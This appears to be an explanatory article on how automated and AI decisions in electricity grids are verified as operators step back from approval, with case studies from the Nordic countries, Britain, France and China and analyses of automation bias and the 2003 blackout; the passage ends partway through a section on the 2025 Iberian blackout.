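# Verifying automated decisions in energy systems as human operators step back

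## What does it mean to verify an automated energy decision?

An automated energy decision is a choice that software makes about running an energy system, such as how much a power station should produce in the next 15 minutes or whether a switch should open. Verifying the decision means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, such as a limit on the power a line may carry. Electricity grids are the main case because software already does much of the work of running them and a mistake in one place can black out a region. Traditionally, an operator, the person in a control room with authority to direct the system, has been the last safeguard on the larger decisions. When the operator no longer checks each decision, the evidence that it is safe has to come from another source.

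### What a grid has to do

Grids carry power from generators over high-voltage transmission lines to local networks and customers. Engineers measure power in megawatts (MW) and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh); one megawatt supplied for one hour is one megawatt-hour. Supply has to match demand at every moment, with charging batteries counted as demand and discharging batteries as supply.

Frequency shows whether electricity supply matches demand. The large generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a primer from the body that writes North America's reliability standards, compares them to a single machine whose speed is the frequency. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short. The normal frequency is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. Small fluctuations are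 constant, but large ones can damage turbine blades, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints a chapter of the official inquiry into the August 2003 blackout. A severe drop triggers relays that disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid.

A grid whose supply matches demand can still have overloaded lines or unsafe voltages. Current heats a line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, the current jumps the gap. Each line therefore has a rating, the most power it may carry, and often a higher rating for emergencies. Voltage also has upper and lower limits, because low voltage damages motors and can develop into an uncontrolled collapse, while high voltage breaks through insulation. Operators can't send power down a chosen line without expensive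 equipment, because power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). The main way to relieve an overloaded line is therefore to change how much power each generator produces.

Lines and generators also fail without warning, and an operator cannot rearrange the grid in the instant after a loss. The N-1 rule therefore requires the grid to be able to lose any single component and stay within its limits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for running Europe's transmission grids, applies this rule by requiring each grid company to keep a list of possible failures, simulate them at least once every 15 minutes and compare the results with its limits. If every flow and voltage is within its limits now, but one failure on the list would cause a breach that the available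 countermeasures could not fix, the regulation still classifies the grid as being in an "alert" state.

A check of compliance with the N-1 rule covers only the failures on the list, so it does not detect omissions. European companies must add combined failures with a common cause when weather or operating conditions make them much more likely, and in a few places, such as some dense cities, operators prepare for two simultaneous losses (N-2). But the regulation suspends the N-1 rule during switching sequences and while a company prepares and activates countermeasures. It also waives the rule where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

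### From measurement to physical action

Dispatch is the choice of how much each generator, battery or flexible load should produce or consume in the next period. Software that makes this choice relies on several earlier calculations.

The first step is measurement. Control-room computers collect flows, voltages and switch positions from across the grid. NERC notes that most of them read their meters in turn every two to six seconds, so the readings are taken at slightly different times. Some meters are also inaccurate, and some communication links fail. State estimation uses these imperfect readings to calculate the grid's most likely current condition.

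Suppose two lines feed a substation, and their meters read 40 MW and 35 MW, while a third meter, on the total, reads 72 MW. The readings can't all be right, because 40 and 35 add up to 75. If engineers trust the meters equally and ignore losses, the best fit changes each reading by 1 MW, to 39, 34 and 73 MW, so that the total matches. A state estimator does the same for thousands of readings. It looks for the grid condition *x* that minimizes the sum of (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*², where *zᵢ* is a reading, *hᵢ*(*x*) is what that meter should read if the grid were in condition *x*, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error. Every later step uses this estimate. Under European rules, a grid counts as being in an emergency if the company running it loses its monitoring tools for more than 30 minutes, even if no line is overloaded.

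The estimate describes the present, but dispatch concerns the next period, so the software also needs a forecast of demand, wind and sunshine. It then searches for the cheapest combination of outputs that respects the limits. This is ordinary optimisation, which computers do well, but much of the judgement comes before and after the search. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, lists work that human dispatchers still do: choosing which problem the optimiser should solve, deciding what to do when no solution satisfies every limit, and turning a solution into switching orders in a safe sequence. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the optimiser works correctly.

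The instruction and the physical action come last. The software sends a generator a new target in megawatts, or a pulse meaning "raise" or "lower", and the generator responds. In other cases, a circuit breaker opens. The order of actions matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that a grid could satisfy the N-1 rule at the end of a switching sequence but break a limit halfway through. A check of the end state alone would miss this violation.

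The time available for all this varies enormously.

| Time scale | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection: relays detect a fault and disconnect equipment | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Seconds | Frequency control: generators react to frequency, and central software corrects their output | Watch, and step in if a problem persists |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Dispatch: software sets outputs for the next period | Review, approve or change the result |
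| A day | Planning: companies schedule plants and maintenance for tomorrow | Study alternatives and decide |

The stages of a grid's response to a disturbance have no sharp boundaries. In NERC's breakdown, the spinning mass of the generators cushions the disturbance for roughly the first 12 seconds, automatic responses at the machines dominate from 10 to 60 seconds, and central correction takes over between one and ten minutes.

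### Verification, validation, explanation and audit

People use these four words loosely, and a decision can pass one of them and fail another.

The *verification* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, takes its core definition from the international standard ISO 9000: objective evidence that something fulfils its specified requirements. An example from NERC shows why it matters which requirement is specified. A region has agreed to import 300 MW and is actually importing 310 MW, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The requirement on the region concerns its "area control error", which combines how far its exchanges with its neighbours are off schedule and how much help it owes in correcting the frequency. Counting imports as negative, the first part is −310 − (−300) = −10 MW. The region's share of frequency support is 50 MW for every 0.1 hertz, so a deviation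 of 0.01 hertz contributes +5 MW. The total is −5 MW, so the region is 5 MW short and its generators should produce more. Someone verifying that instruction against frequency alone would wrongly reject it, because high frequency means too much supply.

Validation checks whether the requirement and the model behind it fit the real system. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's engineering handbook, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the product "was realized right", from validation, which checks whether it was the right product. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework quotes a definition that ties validation to a specific intended use. For a grid controller, that use is controlling a particular grid in its present condition.

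Suppose software raises a power station's output and the flow on a nearby line climbs to 480 MW. The company's database gives the line a limit of 500 MW, so the decision passes verification. But last year a crew replaced a component at one end of the line with a weaker one, which lowered the true limit to 450 MW, and nobody updated the database. The equipment overheats even though every calculation is correct. This is a failure of validation, and repeating the verification with better software would not have found it. The reverse also happens, when the model is accurate and the database has the correct 450 MW limit, but a faulty optimiser schedules 460 MW on the line. Verification catches that error. To guard against the first problem, the European rulebook requires companies to validate their limits again whenever they change a component.

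Explaining a decision is different from verifying it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, and distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Suppose a neural network cuts the output of a wind farm, and the operator's screen gives a heavily loaded line as the reason. The line was heavily loaded, and the cut kept it within its limit, but the network had learned from its training data to cut that wind farm on weekday evenings. The decision passes verification even though the explanation is false. The operator may discover this only when the line is heavily loaded on a Sunday morning and the network doesn't cut the output. An accurate explanation can also accompany a bad decision. In the previous paragraph's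 example, "The flow was below the 500 MW limit in the database" would accurately explain the mistaken decision.

NIST's *audit* entry defines an audit as an independent review of records and activities against set criteria. Auditors usually check whether people and systems followed the rules. The company with the overheated line could pass an audit if it ran the approved software and used the official database as its procedures required. A good auditor would ask who maintains the database, but only if the criteria cover it. Conversely, a safe dispatch decision fails an audit if nobody kept the inputs.

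### The controller, the decision and the record

Verification also needs an object, and there are three candidates, at different moments.

Engineers can verify the controller before it goes into use, by testing it or, in some cases, by formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that covers every input in a defined range. The advantage is that one body of evidence supports every later decision. NASA runs its verification programme once for a design, however many units it builds, as long as the design does not change. That condition is hard to meet for software, because retraining a neural network changes the design. Zhang and colleagues argue that conventional optimisers and networks with fixed weights can at least be frozen for review, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on what it has read and remembered and which tools it has. They want the agent's autonomy revalidated whenever its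 memory or set of tools changes.

The second object of verification is the individual decision, just before execution. A runtime check independently tests the proposed action against the limits. *Grid-Agent*, a research prototype, does this by pairing a planning agent with a separate validation agent. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial that describes the prototype, recommends a "verification gate" that compares results with physical and operating limits before they reach the operator. Such a check is attractive for controllers that nobody fully understands, because it does not depend on how the controller arrived at its proposal. However, it relies on the state estimate and has to finish before the decision is due.

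The third kind of verification takes place after the decision, when someone uses the decision record (the stored inputs, software version, output and checks) to reconstruct what happened. This is too late to stop the decision, but it can expose a faulty meter or a check that someone had switched off. It is also often the only way to find out whether the first two kinds of verification worked.

Evidence about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. A controller with an excellent test history can still issue a dangerous instruction because one measurement is wrong. Blocking that instruction does not correct the measurement, and the next decision will use it too.

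### Four degrees of authority

The importance of verification depends on the software's autonomy level, which is how far it may act before a person must approve or can intervene. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in IT departments, sensibly assigns levels by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. A program that starts choosing its own diagnostic queries has become more capable, but it has gained no authority if it still cannot change anything.

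Four degrees are enough for energy systems:

1. **The system advises.** GridOptions works like this. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, and the operator chooses.
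2. **The system acts after approval.** It prepares a complete action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) places real-time dispatch here, with a human approving the output targets.
3. **The system acts within limits under supervision.** It may, for example, adjust voltages or battery charging inside bounds that people set beforehand, while an operator watches and can take over. Zhang and colleagues call the bounds an envelope, and the matter goes to a person when the system strays outside it.
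4. **The system acts unsupervised.** Nobody is watching closely enough to intervene in time.

Published scales do not exactly match this one. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* places "black-box AI", with people handling the edge cases, one step above human approval. This combines the type of software with the authority it has, which are separate properties. A simple protective relay can disconnect a line in milliseconds without anyone's consent, while the far more sophisticated GridOptions cannot act on its own.

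The time available for a decision limits how closely a person can check it. Protection systems act too fast for a person to approve each action. Zhang and colleagues would keep AI agents out of protection loops altogether, because the devices there have to behave predictably and pass formal tests before installation. They see a use for agents in decisions that take minutes to days, but even there they doubt that a person can digest every output of a system that produces a new plan every fifteen minutes.

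### A town with two lines

A small hypothetical grid illustrates these ideas. Two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, bring power to a town that needs 120 MW. Imported power costs 20 euros per MWh, and power from the town's own generator costs 80. For each dispatch period, software decides how much to import and how much to generate locally.

Importing all 120 MW is the cheapest choice, at 2,400 euros an hour. The two lines are identical and have the same impedance, so each carries 60 MW, below its 100 MW rating. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW, which is 20 MW above its rating.

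A real grid company might have more leeway than this example allows. European rules permit a temporary overload after a failure if the company has countermeasures ready and can apply them in time, and they can waive the N-1 rule for a purely local problem. In the example, the N-1 rule applies in full, and the surviving line may not carry more than 100 MW, even briefly.

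## Which energy decisions are already made without an operator?

Protection relays and automatic generation control, the central software that corrects generators' output, have long acted without anyone's approval. Norway's grid company, Statnett, starts a Nordic version of this software for the whole region based on frequency, according to *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025), a joint document of the region's grid companies from the Nordic Operations Development Group. In Finland, the market for the energy used in these corrections sets a new price every four seconds. This automation can fail. On 29 March 2026, a communication fault between grid companies left Fingrid, the Finnish one, without any signal for Nordic frequency restoration all day, according to its *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026).

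In the past few years, software has also taken over decisions on a scale of minutes, which operators had time to make themselves.

### Balancing in the Nordic countries

When demand or wind differs from the forecast, a grid company has to correct the difference by buying balancing energy. Owners of power stations, batteries and large loads offer to produce or consume more or less at a stated price, and the grid company accepts the cheapest suitable offers. In the Nordic countries, software has placed the routine orders since 4 March 2025. Operators there used to do much of this by hand, and the main reserve is still officially called the "manual" frequency restoration reserve.

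Statnett's *Balanseringsprosess og fallback* (2024) describes the process. The company wrote this guide before the launch for the businesses that sell it balancing energy. A program calculates the imbalance in each price zone every ten seconds. At least every five minutes, another program forecasts the imbalance for the next two hours and converts it into an amount of reserve to buy. Other software calculates how much more power the lines between zones can carry. It also screens the sellers' offers for local problems, removing some and selecting others that would relieve an overloaded line. An algorithm shared by the Nordic companies then picks the cheapest combination of offers that the lines between zones can carry. Statnett's computers check the selected offers for overloads, add any corrections and send the orders. The cycle repeats every 15 minutes, and in normal operation the operators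 mainly watch their screens.

Operators can still suspend a single offer, a group of power stations or a whole zone from the automatic selection. If a power station fails between two runs of the algorithm, they judge what the grid needs and order it directly. When the automatic orders fall short, Statnett's software proposes extra ones, but an operator has to approve them. The same control room therefore works at two autonomy levels, since the software places routine orders itself under supervision.

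Statnett also planned for failures. If the shared algorithm returns nothing, or returns an answer that fails Statnett's check because it contains too many offers, Statnett selects offers with its own local software. As a last resort, operators do the work manually, telephoning power companies to order an amount of power in a particular zone.

Frequency has improved since the launch. Statnett's *Report on balancing 2026* (2026) gives 10,330 minutes outside the normal band of 49.9 to 50.1 hertz in 2024 and 5,094 in 2025, about half as many. The European limit is 15,000 minutes a year. Statnett credits the automation, but the Nordic companies also raised their purchases of the fast automatic reserve to 500 MW in each direction when the new system started, then cut them back in steps. Fingrid's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (2025) also credits the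 move to 15-minute trading and new batteries that respond quickly. Frequency did not get worse when operators stopped placing the routine orders, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the automation.

### Dispatch in Australia and Britain

Australia's main electricity market automates all of dispatch. AEMO, the market operator, runs software that calculates new output targets for the large generators every five minutes and sends them electronically. Its staff set the limits the software works within and can direct a generator to depart from its target, but they do not approve each result.

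Britain has automated less of the decision. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is moving its control room onto new software called the Open Balancing Platform. Engineers still made the decisions when using an early function, bulk dispatch, but could send many instructions to small units in one step. National Grid ESO, as NESO was then called, expected this to ease the control room's workload. It also changed which batteries ran. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* explains that engineers had used large batteries more than small ones because large ones were easier to instruct in the time available. After the relaunch of bulk dispatch for batteries, size no longer made a difference and price mattered more.

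NESO has since planned to automate more of the dispatch decision. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a change due from April 2026, in which engineers set the limit for a congested part of the grid and an optimiser works out the cheapest dispatch within it. Even so, NESO describes the benefit of its national optimisation as better "dispatch advice", and its *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* presents the platform as support for engineers' decisions. NESO also added a dedicated battery dispatch engineer to the control room as it automated, with cover around the clock.

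Britain publishes a "skip rate", which looks like an override rate, the share of the software's decisions that people reject or change. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction at a higher price than an alternative that the control room could have used. Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026) puts the rate at 43% in January 2025 and 32% in December 2025. For batteries alone, the rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026).

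But skips and overrides can occur separately. Suppose a battery offers energy at £80 per MWh and a gas plant offers it at £100. The software recommends the gas plant because the battery could not sustain its output for long enough, and the engineer agrees. This may count as a skip because the control room passed over the cheaper offer, even though the engineer followed the software. An engineer could also override the software without a skip, by rejecting an expensive recommendation and choosing the cheapest offer.

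### Local controllers in France

The French transmission company, RTE, has automated a narrower decision. Wind and solar farms rarely all produce their maximum at once, so RTE builds less grid than the maximum would require. When a line would otherwise overload, RTE orders some farms to cut their output and compensates the owners. It is installing controllers that make these cuts across a whole zone (RTE, 2025).

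*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes zonal controllers that each cover about ten substations and work in a closed loop, measuring the grid, acting and measuring again with no person in between. Each controller uses model predictive control, in which a model of the zone predicts how the flows would develop under different sequences of actions and the controller chooses the best sequence. It carries out only the first step, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements so that forecast errors do not build up. The control centre sets targets for the controller over minutes to days, and protection relays below it remain the last resort.

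France's energy regulator, CRE (2025), counted 3 of these controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. It has set RTE targets for another 50 between 2025 and 2028. RTE estimates that planning around occasional cuts saved about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024, while the cuts cost about €15 million a year. But because RTE didn't build the lines it would otherwise have needed, it now depends on those cuts being made. If a controller fails on a windy day, an operator may be able to order them instead.

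The controllers also depend on telecommunications. In *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*, Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026) linked simulators of the grid, the communication network and the controller to test how such systems perform when communications fail. All three authors work at RTE, so the company is at least studying the problem, but simulations don't show how the controllers have performed in operation.

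### AI dispatch in China

The Nordic algorithm and the French controllers use optimisation, but a pilot in Xinchang County, in Zhejiang province, China, uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good results). Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes how the system responded on 12 June 2026, when a surge of solar power sent electricity backwards through the local grid. It issued commands to stop hydropower units and changed how five lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow.

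Xinhua mentions no human approval, so this appears to be a learned controller acting by itself on a working grid. But the report is a state news agency's account of one success, and it does not say how many commands the system has issued, how many were blocked by people, or what happens when the system is wrong.

Other Chinese projects are harder to classify. In July 2026, a company in Sichuan launched an AI platform for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) lists dispatch among the platform's functions, but its only detailed example is forecasting river flows and planning from those forecasts, which now takes about 10 minutes instead of one to two hours. Xinhua does not say who approves the dispatch. In the city of Jiaxing, the grid company calls its AI system a "virtual chief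 dispatcher". The name overstates the system's authority, since in the example China Daily (2025) gives, a human dispatcher dealt with a fault after a typhoon with the system's help.

AI mostly assists dispatch decisions in China, according to Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project on virtual power plants (groups of small batteries and loads coordinated by software) and spoke to Dialogue Earth for *How far can AI improve China’s power grid?* That may change. In May 2026, the National Energy Administration named 51 priority uses of AI in energy and invited companies to propose pilots (*关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知*).

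The Nordic, British, French and Xinchang systems compare as follows.

| System | Who or what decides | How people can intervene | Published figure | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic balancing | Shared algorithm, every 15 minutes | Suspend offers or order reserves directly | Norway did not use its hand-ordered emergency reserve in 2025 | Local software, then telephone orders |
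| Britain's Open Balancing Platform | Engineers, with software's advice | Issue the instructions themselves | Skip rate of 32% in December 2025 | Engineers can send instructions manually |
| French zonal controllers | Local controller | Set targets from the control centre | 15 controllers at the end of 2024 | Relays protect the equipment |
| Xinchang pilot | Learned controller | Not reported | One reported intervention by the controller | Not reported |

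None of these figures is an override rate. The Norwegian one is the closest, because operators order that reserve manually. Statnett had 800 MW of it under contract from March 2025 and used none. But the reserve is for rare emergencies, so we can learn little about everyday supervision from a year without one.

An override rate would be hard to define for the Nordic system. An operator who suspends an offer before the algorithm runs changes the result without rejecting any output, so counting rejected outputs would miss the intervention. Grid companies would need to publish separate counts of suspended offers, direct orders and switches to a fallback.

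### What machine learning does in most control rooms

Xinchang is unusual because most machine learning in control rooms forecasts or advises, like the GridOptions tool in the previous section. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas, reported two applications of its own in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual market prices. ERCOT listed its other ideas as potential uses. In France, CRE found few AI applications mature enough to use, and most of its examples concern maintenance, such as finding damaged equipment in photographs.

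California's grid operator has gone further with AI agents, but it uses them to review planned outages. It coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generation out of service, plus about 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that AI agents now analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests each night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers see the evidence and keep the final authority, as NERC believes operators should. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the grid operator, and gives no figure for how often the reviewers disagree with the agents.

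### Plans for sites without staff

Some energy companies want to remove people from the site. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is building three platforms for its Yggdrasil field, more than 150 kilometres offshore, and plans to run them from a control room in Stavanger. Two would normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third empty for periods. Production should start in 2027. Aker BP eventually wants a "one-button start-up", in which software restarts pumps, compressors and wells in the right order.

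These are plans for the Yggdrasil field, described in POWER, a trade magazine, by an executive at Siemens Energy, which supplies the field's control systems. The executive writes that operators must keep final authority, and describes AI that recommends actions to them. Yggdrasil would keep its operators but move them ashore. They could still stop a pump from Stavanger, but if a valve jammed, someone would have to travel to the platform. Developers of some small nuclear reactors have also proposed remote or autonomous operation, which nuclear regulators would have to license. There is no evidence yet from these proposals or from Yggdrasil about how often people would have to intervene.

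### Approval, intervention and responsibility

Human operators have stepped back most clearly from routine approval. Nobody signs off each Nordic balancing order, each Australian dispatch target or each cut by a French zonal controller. Legal responsibility and operators' ability to intervene have changed much less, although intervening is becoming harder in practice.

An operator may keep full authority to take over and still be unable to do the whole job, because there is too little time and there are too many suppliers to instruct. Statnett moved from one-hour to 15-minute periods when it automated balancing, and warned that little time remains to switch to manual orders if communication fails. It therefore sends each supplier an empty test order before every quarter-hour, so that operators learn of a broken link as early as possible. Norway had 30 suppliers of this reserve in 2025, and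 an operator cannot phone them all at once. Britain's experience before bulk dispatch suggests that engineers returning to manual work would favour a few large units because they could not instruct many small ones in time.

Grid companies in Europe have remained responsible. The Nordic companies share an algorithm, but each is still responsible for secure operation in its own country, even when the algorithm chose the offers. RTE describes itself as the only body competent to restore France's national balance at any moment, and its local controllers do not change that.

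The law is less settled in China. Gao told Dialogue Earth that current legislation cannot assign responsibility for errors by AI tools, and called this a key obstacle to their use. If Gao is right, unclear responsibility is helping to keep human approval in place, and a law that assigned responsibility could speed up the removal of that approval.

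## Why does verification matter more as operators step back?

Operators do a lot of checking before they approve a decision, though the log may show only a single click. They notice readings that look wrong, use knowledge of the grid that isn't in any database, reject poor recommendations, and fix plans that almost work. A company that removes the approval step also loses that checking. Unless something else catches the same errors, more harmful decisions will reach the grid, even if the software is no worse than before.

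### Checks that nobody records

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this work from inside RTE. When operators think they have a problem, they explore solutions mostly by hand, using experience to choose which ones to test in a simulator. They know the equipment and electrical behavior of their own area in depth, and learning a different area can take months. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) found that operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, have to cross-check the information they need because it is scattered across many systems. They also have to react when the real grid diverges from the forecast.

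The hypothetical town with two lines shows what such checking can catch. To satisfy the N-1 rule, the software should import at most 100 MW of the 120 MW the town needs and take at least 20 MW from the local generator.

Suppose the weather feed fails and the forecasting program reuses yesterday's mild temperatures. It predicts demand of only 90 MW, which one line could carry alone, so the software schedules the generator to shut down. An operator who has just walked in from a hard frost may doubt the forecast. On another day, the operator knows that a crane working where the two lines run side by side could bring down both, so the operator runs the generator harder than the N-1 rule alone would require until the crane has gone.

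Operators also reject and fix plans. The software might propose stopping the generator for 15 minutes to save money, even though restarting it takes two hours. If the generator breaks down, the software may find no solution that meets every limit, and the operator then phones a factory to ask it to use 20 MW less.

The decision record for those days might show changed plans and a cancelled order, but not the reasons for them. Engineers who later specify an automatic replacement could read every procedure in the control room and find no instruction to compare the forecast with the weather outside.

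### How much better the other checks must become

A simple formula shows the size of the gap that operators leave:

harmful decisions per day = *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *h*)

Here *N* is the number of decisions per day and *p* is the share of them that contain a harmful error. Machine checks catch a share *m* of those errors, and people catch a share *h* of the rest.

Software that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, so *N* is 96. This example uses illustrative rates, not measurements: one decision in 1,000 is harmful, machine checks catch 90% of the harmful ones, and operators catch 80% of the rest. Then 96 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00192 harmful decisions get through a day, or about 0.7 a year. Without the operators, about 3.5 a year would get through.

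To bring it back to 0.7, the machine checks would have to catch 98% of errors instead of 90%. They would then let through 2% of errors instead of 10%, a fivefold reduction. In general, the share that gets through has to fall by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*), so good operators are harder to replace than poor ones. If the operators had caught 95% of the remaining errors, the machine checks would have to catch 99.5%.

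Automation can also increase the number of decisions. Statnett's move from one-hour to 15-minute periods quadrupled the number of periods per day. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Situation | *N* | *m* | *h* | Harmful decisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Inattentive operator | 96 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| No operator | 96 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.5 |
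| No operator, better machine checks | 96 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.7 |
| No operator, a decision every five minutes | 288 | 0.90 | 0 | 10.5 |

A company could also make the software itself more accurate. Reducing *p* from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 would have the same effect as raising *m* to 0.98.

The formula counts every harmful decision equally, although a company might tolerate a few brief overloads a year and could not tolerate one blackout. It also gives only an average, and errors often come in groups. If the database still holds a line's old limit after a crew has fitted a weaker component, all 96 decisions that day may be wrong for the same reason.

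That example also shows why *m* can be hard to raise. An operator who has spoken to the maintenance crew may catch the mistake because they have information the software lacks. To replace that operator, the company would have to get the crew's information into the software, for instance by blocking use of the line until someone confirms its new limit.

### Supervision weakens before it ends

The formula also treats *h* as fixed, but people who supervise reliable automation tend to check it less. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for events that almost never happen. Their skills also fade without practice, which leaves them least prepared to step in during the most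 unusual situations.

Marot and colleagues note that Bainbridge used power grids as an introductory example. They conclude that operators of automated grids should be more skilled than before and have a lighter workload. They count over-reliance and the loss of skills among the most damaging risks that AI assistants pose to control rooms.

With the illustrative numbers, an operator would rarely find anything wrong. After the machine checks, one decision in 10,000 is still harmful. At 96 decisions a day, that is one every 104 days. An operator who covers a fifth of the hours would see a harmful decision about once every 17 months and approve roughly 10,000 sound ones in between. If the machine checks improved to 98%, the operator would see one about every seven years. Better machine checks therefore give operators less practice at finding errors and less reason to look for them.

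Automation bias is what psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead an operator to follow a bad recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. An operator who no longer works out each decision may also not know which lines are heavily loaded or why a generator is running, and would have to learn this before taking over.

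NERC warned of both problems in a November 2024 white paper, saying that operators may get into the habit of approving recommendations and may lose track of what the grid is doing. NERC says operators should keep the final say. That rule is sensible, but it does not keep *h* high, because an operator with the authority to refuse any recommendation can still approve the one bad one in 10,000.

If *h* has fallen to 0.2, the illustrative system produces 2.8 harmful decisions a year. A company that still assumes 0.8 would underestimate its risk by a factor of four. It might then remove the operators, see harmful decisions rise only from 2.8 to 3.5 a year, and wrongly conclude that operators had never caught many of them, when most of their checking had been lost before they were removed.

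Some designs are meant to prevent this. With GridOptions, the advisory tool at TenneT, the operator has to compare several options rather than accept or reject one answer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Marot and colleagues also recommend regular training and manual problem-solving.

It is much less clear how far *h* falls in a grid control room. Marot and colleagues based their warning on research into automation and human judgement, and Koster observed operators at one company. Neither compared how many errors operators caught with and without automation. The figure of 0.2 could be too low or too high, so a grid company would need to measure its own, for example by inserting known errors into a training simulator.

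### August 2003: two hours without alarms

Two large blackouts, neither of them caused by AI, show how people and software can depend on something that nobody has checked.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the blackout began in Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at 14:14. Operators rely on alarms to learn that a line has disconnected or gone over its limit, and nothing on their screens showed that the alarms had stopped. They took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. The company's computer staff restarted a failed server at 15:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff did not ask the operators about them.

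MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability across the region, could have caught the problem, but its state estimator was not working for most of the afternoon. From about 12:15, the estimator could not match its readings to its model because the model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An engineer corrected the line's status but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on after switching them off to investigate. When MISO's staff discovered this, the wrong status for another line spoiled the results again. The estimator did not return to normal until 16:04.

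Meanwhile, three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, though all three were carrying less than their rated power. Running a line at its rated power is safe only if the company keeps the trees below it short, and FirstEnergy had let them grow. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 an overload disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, and the failures began to spread far beyond Ohio in a cascade that was almost over by 16:13.

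A neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and others called later to report trouble. But FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarms, and they did not realise until about 15:45 that their computers were failing. Their informal checking had come to depend on the same software it was supposed to check.

The operators had time to act. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line disconnected would have prevented the wider blackout. The line disconnected almost two hours after the alarms failed and an hour after the first line hit a tree. The operators had the authority to cut demand but didn't know they needed to.

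Much of what went unverified was simple. Nobody had confirmed that the alarm software was running, that the state estimator had the right line statuses or that the trees were short enough for the line ratings to hold. A program that sent a test alarm every minute, and warned the operators when it failed to arrive, could have exposed the alarm failure at 14:15. Statnett applies the same idea to communication links by sending empty test orders.

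### April 2025: 84 seconds

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left much less time. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), it affected about 55 million people and was the first major blackout to result from excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a 49-member panel of experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate. The panel's leaders came from companies that the blackout had not affected.

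Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so companies have to control voltage locally. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one can produce it, so reducing the flow on a line tends to raise the voltage.

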